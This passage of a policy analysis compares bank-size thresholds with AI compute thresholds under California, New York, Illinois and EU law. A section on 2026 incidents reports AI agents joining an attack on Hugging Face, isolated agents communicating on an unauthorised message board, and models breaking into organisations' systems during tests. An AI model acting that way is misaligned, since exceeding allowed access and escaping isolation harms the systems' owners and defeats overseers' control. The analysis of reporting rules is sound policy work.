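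New York's original act used a different second test, which was whether a developer had spent $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. That test would have covered a well-funded start-up with few customers, and spending on compute is more directly related to what a model can do than sales are. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The change gave developers consistent rules across states, but New York lost the better test for finding small companies with powerful models.

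### Who can check the number

The state AI laws have no equivalent of the quarterly filings and audits that show regulators how large a bank is. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to report how much compute it used, and a company that believes its model took 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't file anything.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so from 2027 the public will know which companies consider themselves above both thresholds, but not which models are above the compute threshold or how much compute was used. Officials in both states could add a question about compute to the form, but only companies that already consider themselves covered would answer it.

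Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is true of safety practices, because the auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has followed its framework and published the right documents. But a company that has wrongly placed itself below the compute threshold will not hire an auditor, so the audit cannot correct that mistake.

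The EU asks for more. A provider's notification must include its compute estimate and the method used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It received its full enforcement powers in August 2026. It still relies on providers to notify it, but it can then question their estimates.

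Employees are another possible check. SB 53 protects those who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster and knows the compute total may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total, but developers of closed models rarely publish the details needed, and estimates for models released in 2026 are scarce. An estimate may also be precise enough for one threshold but not another. If an analyst puts a model at 8 × 10^25 operations but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure lies between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but only part of it is above California's.

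### Which models are above the lines

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The EU's threshold covers more models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 already above it at the end of 2024.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, one of the few whose total training compute has been published, falls between the EU's threshold and the states'. By outside estimates, DeepSeek's models from late 2025 are below both. Singer and Phillips-Robins use these models to show what the threshold misses, because a US government testing centre found them far easier to hijack or trick into breaking their rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

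Providers notify the Commission rather than the public. Unless a provider announces its notification, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing model is below the threshold, is under review or belongs to a company that failed to report it.

There is also little public record of enforcement, which has had little time to begin. California's attorney general could act from January 2026 and the Commission could impose fines from August, while New York and Illinois have to wait until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, still lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53.

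### The incidents of 2026

The same report notes that AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. Two cases became well known. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a July test of hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that were set up wrongly.

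These models plausibly exceeded 10^26 operations, since they came from two of the largest developers, some months after Singer and Phillips-Robins expected more laboratories to cross that threshold. But without published totals or reliable outside estimates, nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The models were very probably above the EU's lower threshold.

Even if the models were above California's threshold, the companies may not have had to report the break-ins. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

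| Kind of incident | Does it fit the break-ins? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | no, on the reported facts |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | no, on the reported facts |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | no, on the reported facts |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | possibly, for OpenAI |

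The last kind excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce. OpenAI's test was designed to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. An official could reasonably call that getting around controls, but would also have to find that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Anthropic's case looks weaker, because a model can reach real systems through a faulty test without deceiving anyone.

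Both companies earn well over $500 million a year, so if they were frontier developers, they also had to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, whether or not an incident had occurred. Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public cannot tell whether either company reported the break-ins to the state unless the company discloses it. California's first report on incidents is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals.

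New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so their laws would probably have changed little except to shorten the deadline. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. That duty applied here only if the harm was serious enough and, for a model used only inside a company, if the act covered the model.

In these cases, the definition of an incident may have mattered more than the compute threshold. A state could lower its threshold tenfold and still not receive a report of a break-in that hurt nobody. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned that California's high bar for reports would spare companies some work but might leave governments with too little information.

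### A federal review with no published line

The federal government took a different approach in June 2026, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in early August that the group had published no criteria for which models it would review, and that the White House intended to keep the framework secret.

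Participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot create new legal duties without authority from Congress. But De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, argues that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. In the first eight weeks of the executive order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, and the government did not publicly explain how it chose them.

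A review based on judgement can cover models that a compute threshold misses. Officials could examine a model trained with 10^25 operations if they thought it was good at cyberattacks, even though California would require nothing from its developer. Officials also have a reason to keep some details secret, since a published list of tests would help a developer prepare its model to pass them.

De Mooy accepts both points but argues that the government could still publish what triggers a review. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Companies could look up which strengths of encryption needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She would use compute or a capability measure as a public first filter and update it over time. Officials would then consider dangerous-capability tests, changes after training and how widely the developer planned to release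 the model.

Without a published trigger, a developer cannot predict whether a model will face review or plan its release accordingly, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar companies alike. A developer that disagrees with California about its compute total can argue about a number in court, but under Executive Order 14409, as De Mooy describes it, a developer might not know what threshold it was supposed to have exceeded.

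The federal review is also a poor substitute for the state laws. All three states can let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, and Illinois would also require that standard to include independent audits. The federal review is a voluntary look at a model before release and includes neither incident reporting nor independent audits, so developers above the state thresholds would still have to file their own reports.

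## 2026: Revising both kinds of line

The main thresholds for large US banks date from 2018 and 2019, and the economy has grown by about 40% in cash terms since then. During 2026 the Fed, members of Congress and the banks' trade associations all proposed raising these thresholds and tying them to economic growth. Compute thresholds are newer, but by November 2026 people were already arguing about which figure a federal AI law should use. The first official review of California's definitions is due by January 1, 2027.

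### Plans for the bank thresholds

In January, Bowman's *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) described banks that grow steadily, keep the same business model and take no new risks, yet cross an asset threshold and come under rules meant for more complex firms. Her "simple solution" was to adjust thresholds by nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, which rises with both inflation and real growth. She also questioned relying on assets alone and suggested considering a bank's business model and risk profile.

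Reuters reported in September that some duties now starting at $100 billion would instead start at about $150 billion, and that the Category II threshold would rise from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion. On October 6, Bowman said the Fed's board would consider proposals before the end of the year, including an adjustment every five years. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, she gave no new numbers for the large-bank categories. She criticised the $10 billion threshold for community banks but accepted that a bank's activities could justify stricter or lighter treatment. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that in testimony on December 1 she described the threshold proposal as still in development. The proposal would cover only regulations that the Fed issues by itself.

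That limit matters because the Fed shares some of its rules with other regulators, and Congress sets some of its thresholds. The Fed can stop applying most enhanced standards to banks between $100 billion and $150 billion, since the 2018 law left those standards to its discretion. But the law requires the Fed to stress-test every group above $100 billion, and only Congress can change that. The Fed shares the liquidity coverage ratio and the capital rules with two other agencies, so a Fed-only regulation would not change them.

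Several bills in Congress would go further. In January, Banking Dive reported that French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, and Representative Andy Barr had proposed a package that would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP. Another House bill, H.R. 6553, would make regulators adjust the thresholds in their own rules for large banks every five years. According to Congress Docket, they would multiply each threshold by GDP in the latest full year and divide by GDP in the year before the threshold took effect. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in September that Senator Katie Britt would introduce an indexing bill in the Senate, whose banking committee had spent most of its time on cryptocurrency.

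ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) describes a joint letter in June from the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The groups asked the Fed to quickly raise the thresholds to account for growth and inflation since 2019, index them automatically, and then reconsider the number of categories. They argued that indexing would let banks grow without buying competitors. Research on the $10 billion threshold gives this some support, since banks near it limited their growth and then often crossed it by acquiring other banks.

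The case against a higher threshold rests mainly on the failures of 2023. Signature Bank had about $110 billion in assets, yet the government thought its failure was dangerous enough to justify protecting all its depositors. Signature was outside the four categories because it had no holding company. A similar bank with a holding company would be in Category IV today and could lose many of its duties if the threshold rose to $150 billion. Supporters of a higher threshold can point out that those duties did not prevent SVB's failure, though most of them began to apply to SVB too late to be a fair test of whether they work.

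### What the index does to the numbers

*Risk Quantum*, the data service of the trade publication Risk.net, calculated the effect of Bowman's suggestion in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. Nominal GDP had grown by 41.8% since the Fed last set the thresholds, or about 6% a year over roughly six years. The table raises the main thresholds by 41.8%, then adds another year of growth at the same pace to extend the estimate to the end of 2026.

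| Threshold from 2018–2019 | Raised by 41.8% | After another year at 6% | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion on a risk indicator | $106 billion | $113 billion | the Fed, with other regulators for capital and liquidity rules |
| $100 billion in assets | $142 billion | $150 billion | the Fed for most duties, Congress for the Fed's stress test |
| $250 billion in assets | $355 billion | $376 billion | Congress |
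| $700 billion in assets | $993 billion | $1,052 billion | the Fed, with other regulators for capital and liquidity rules |

The figures Reuters reported are therefore close to what a GDP index would produce. The index would move five banks out of Category III and put two, Synchrony and Flagstar, below the threshold for large banks, by Risk Quantum's count. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, counted six beneficiaries in June. American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business were among those that would gain most.

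Indexing a threshold works well against gradual growth. A bank with $60 billion in assets that grows at the average rate of 7.7% a year reaches a fixed $100 billion threshold in about seven years, but takes about 32 years if the threshold rises by 6% a year.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Nominal GDP was about $15 trillion in 2010 and about $21.5 trillion in 2019, so Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold would have grown to about $72 billion by 2019. A further 41.8% increase after 2019 brings it to roughly $102 billion. Relative to GDP, today's $100 billion threshold is therefore about as high as the one Congress set in 2010, and a $150 billion threshold would be about 50% higher. Supporters of the increase can answer that Congress decided in 2018 that $50 billion had been too low all along, but that argument is about which banks are dangerous, which can't be determined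 from GDP growth.

In a statement published on March 19, Fed governor Christopher Waller separated the question of whether to index thresholds from now on from that of whether to undo the effects of not having indexed them in the past (Federal Reserve, 2026). He favoured doing both. Indexing from now on is easier to defend, because it only stops a bank's duties from changing when its relative size has not changed. Undoing the past effects also assumes that the old threshold was right when regulators chose it, and the Fed's reasons for its 2019 thresholds were fairly loose.

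The proposal Waller was supporting already contains an index. In March, the Federal Reserve proposed revising the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the largest banks. Those banks calculate two scores. Method 1 measures a bank's share of a world total, so a bank that grows at the same pace as the others keeps the same score. Method 2 multiplies dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, so its score rises whenever the bank grows. PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks* explains that Method 2 scores had grown 20 percentage points more than Method 1 scores since the end of 2019. The Fed would divide the coefficients by 1.2 to remove the difference, which would turn a score of 600 into 500. It would then adjust them every year by the three-year average growth of nominal GDP. It would skip the adjustment if that average were negative, so a long recession would not raise capital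 requirements while banks were losing money.

Adjusting every five years instead would produce sudden jumps. At 6% a year, a $150 billion threshold would stay fixed for five years and then rise to about $200 billion. A bank with $140 billion that grew as fast as the economy would cross $150 billion after about 14 months and have extra duties for almost four years, until the threshold rose above its $187 billion in assets. Annual adjustment avoids this, but banks then have to plan around a threshold that changes every year.

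ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported a proposal by the bankers' association to base future adjustments on the total size of the banking industry instead. This would keep each threshold at the same share of the industry. But if banks expanded together in a lending boom, the thresholds would rise with them, and duties would get lighter just as the danger of many banks failing together grew. Indexing to GDP would raise the thresholds more slowly in those years.

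### Why indexing would not have caught SVB

No form of indexing would have made SVB's duties apply sooner. If the Fed had raised its $100 billion threshold by 6% every year from the end of 2019, the threshold would have been about $112 billion two years later, when SVB had $211 billion in assets. SVB was growing by about 15% a quarter, so it would have crossed the indexed threshold perhaps two months after it crossed the actual one. If the Fed had adjusted the threshold every five years instead, the first change would have come at the end of 2024, after SVB had failed.

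An indexed version of the 2010 threshold, at $72 billion, would have caught SVB during 2020, since the bank was almost exactly that size at the end of 2019. But that result is due entirely to the lower starting point, since the $50 billion threshold without an index covered SVB even earlier.

The Fed could have reached SVB sooner with a rule that responds to growth. For example, the duties could take effect at once for any group with more than $50 billion in assets that had grown by 50% within a year. At an even 15% a quarter, SVB would have met that test in about nine months, well before it had bought most of its bonds. Mergers would also trigger the rule, but a bank that has just absorbed a large competitor may well deserve a closer look. In January, Bowman gave business model and risk profile as examples of a more nuanced approach, but not speed of growth.

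### Two other bank proposals

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a far larger change in December 2025. It would raise the threshold for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The number of organisations covered would fall from 31 to five. The standards require a bank to have a detailed system for managing risk, a written three-year strategic plan, limits on concentrated risks and a board that oversees all this.

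Indexing cannot explain that change. The OCC adopted the $50 billion threshold in 2014, when nominal GDP was about $17.6 trillion, and adjusting it for GDP growth since then would raise it to a little under $90 billion. The OCC argues that rules of such "extreme prescriptiveness" make sense only for the largest and most complex banks. Opponents can point to SVB, which had no permanent chief risk officer for much of its last year. The OCC's standards address that sort of weakness, although they never applied to SVB because the OCC did not supervise it. The proposal would keep the OCC's power to apply the standards to a smaller bank that it finds highly complex or unusually risky. An examiner would have to make that case for each bank, and the reviews of SVB found that examiners were slow to do so.

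A March 2026 capital proposal deals more directly with one of SVB's problems, unrealised losses. The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes the package as a new attempt to complete the Basel III rules, an international agreement on bank capital, after strong opposition to a 2023 version. The full new method would apply to Categories I and II, while changes to the simpler standard method would reach almost every bank. Regulators expect capital requirements to fall modestly overall, but the package would also make some banks count some of their unrealised losses in capital. If rates rise and such a bank's bonds lose value, its capital ratio would fall in the same quarter, regardless of its size or growth.

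This would have only partly helped with SVB, because most of its losses were on bonds it had classed as held to maturity. A rule that excludes those bonds still gives banks a reason to class bonds that way. Even so, investors would have learned more about SVB from a measure that falls when bond prices fall than from any change to the $100 billion threshold.

### How many models a fixed compute line will cover

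Compute thresholds go out of date much faster than bank size thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) projected how much compute developers will use for training and divided it among models of different sizes based on how it was divided in earlier years. They forecast with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

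The total would have to grow by 50% to 100% a year to reach the forecast range from the 20 or so models at the end of 2024. The number of new models above the threshold would also rise each year, so officials' work would keep increasing even if they dealt with every earlier model promptly.

Kumar and Manning compared this with a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. That definition would cover about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number that a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for.

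The forecast is less certain than its range suggests because it depends on developers continuing to divide compute between large and small models roughly as they have in the past. The move towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may change that pattern, as GPT-5 suggests. If developers use more of their chips for experiments and for serving customers, fewer models will cross 10^25 than forecast. But total spending on chips has grown so quickly that the number above the threshold will very probably still rise.

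### Who can move the compute thresholds

SB 53 sets California's compute threshold in statute. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider the thresholds that other governments use and consult researchers, companies and the open-source community. It must also aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify.

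Compute thresholds meet the first two aims better than capability tests do, but they fall short on the third as long as developers don't disclose their compute totals. The Department of Technology can only advise, so a change would need a new law.

The EU can act faster. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it by objecting, normally within three months.

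The Fed's planned five-year cycle would be far too slow for compute thresholds. If nominal GDP grows by 6% a year, a bank threshold has to rise by about a third after five years to keep pace. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 243 in that time. California's yearly review is closer to the right pace, but it only helps if legislators act on it.

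### The argument over 10^25 in Washington

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a federal law on AI safety. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded on November 30 by criticising a draft bill attributed to the company, which he said would apply from 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this threshold is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, which the article puts at roughly 10^27. Sacks said smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, while well-funded laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

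Other proposals in Congress have set higher thresholds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California, New York and Illinois. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing these systems.

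Sacks's point about over-inclusion is sound but limited. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that a 10^25 threshold would cover more than 100 models within about two years, many of them well behind the leading models by then. But Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chip rental alone, which few independent developers could afford. A smaller company's compliance costs would depend on whether the bill also has a revenue test like California's, and on whether it requires only a notification or a full safety programme.

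A comparison with the largest models also leaves out improvements in training methods. If methods become 3× more efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in October 2026 performs about as well as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 in October 2023, which is above the threshold President Biden chose at the time. A threshold of 10^25 can therefore be 100 times below today's largest runs and still set a higher bar for capability than the 2023 order did. Whether it is too low depends on whether the law is meant to follow the leading developers or to cover every model with abilities that worried officials in 2023.

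### Why one index cannot fix a compute threshold

Raising a dollar threshold in line with GDP roughly corrects its drift, because the drift goes in one direction. A fixed compute threshold drifts in both directions at once, covering more unremarkable models as developers spend more on training and missing a growing number of capable models as methods improve.

The corrections conflict. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year. After three years, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would need to move as follows:

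| What the threshold should follow | Change each year | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| the largest training runs | multiplied by 4 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| a fixed level of performance | divided by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,700. The lower one is slightly more than the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so it would cover a huge number of ordinary models. The higher one would exempt nearly everyone except the largest developers. Averaging them would bring the threshold back near 10^25 and keep both errors.

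A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing an index. A threshold meant to give early notice of unusually large training runs needs to rise. One meant to track a particular dangerous ability would have to fall so far that compute would barely distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and the regulator would need another measure.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

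A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, keeps the number of covered models stable and needs no vote each time the industry grows. But a developer cannot apply it without knowing how much compute its largest competitor used, which is usually secret. A regulator could collect the totals confidentially and publish one figure each year, much as the Fed plans to do with its surcharge coefficients. The regulator would need the power to demand those totals, which the state laws don't expressly provide.

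A relative threshold also makes the second error worse. Under the growth rates in the table, matching a model that just reached the threshold in the first year would take a 27th of the compute three years later, while the threshold would be 64 times higher. Each year, a group could build a dangerous model with compute further below the threshold.

Capability tests address that error because they measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it. They can also reflect gains from distillation, and from tools and longer reasoning if the tester allows them. It is hard to decide which models to test, since thorough tests are expensive and a developer below a compute threshold has no duty to pay for them. Regulators could use cheap public benchmarks as a first filter and require thorough tests of any released model that scores close to the leaders. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would have been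 a candidate despite its modest training compute. However, this filter works only after release, which is too late to prevent copies of a downloadable model from spreading.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for a threshold based on a feature of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of a feature of the model. This is closer to how bank regulation works. A spending threshold would cover a company that spends billions whether the money went to pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments, so GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would fall under the same duties. Auditors could check much of the spending from the company's accounts. Like the spending test in New York's original act, the threshold would also cover a well-funded start-up with no customers yet.

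A spending threshold would mainly miss small developers that copy a stronger model cheaply. Like the bank thresholds, it would need to be indexed to inflation, and probably also to the falling price of computation. The law would have to count affiliated companies together, or developers could stay below the threshold by dividing their spending among affiliates. The cases of Signature and First Republic give lawmakers good reason to define "developer" as carefully as they set the number.

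Designation can fill some of these gaps. The OCC would keep a power to designate risky banks below $700 billion, and the Commission can already designate models below 10^25 operations. These powers are of little use unless officials know about the banks and models below the thresholds, and the Commission knows much less about smaller models than the OCC does about smaller banks. The Commission could learn more by asking for a one-page notice at, say, 10^24 operations, with the model's name, compute and main benchmark scores. This would cover far more models, but developers would already have the information, so sending it would take little effort.
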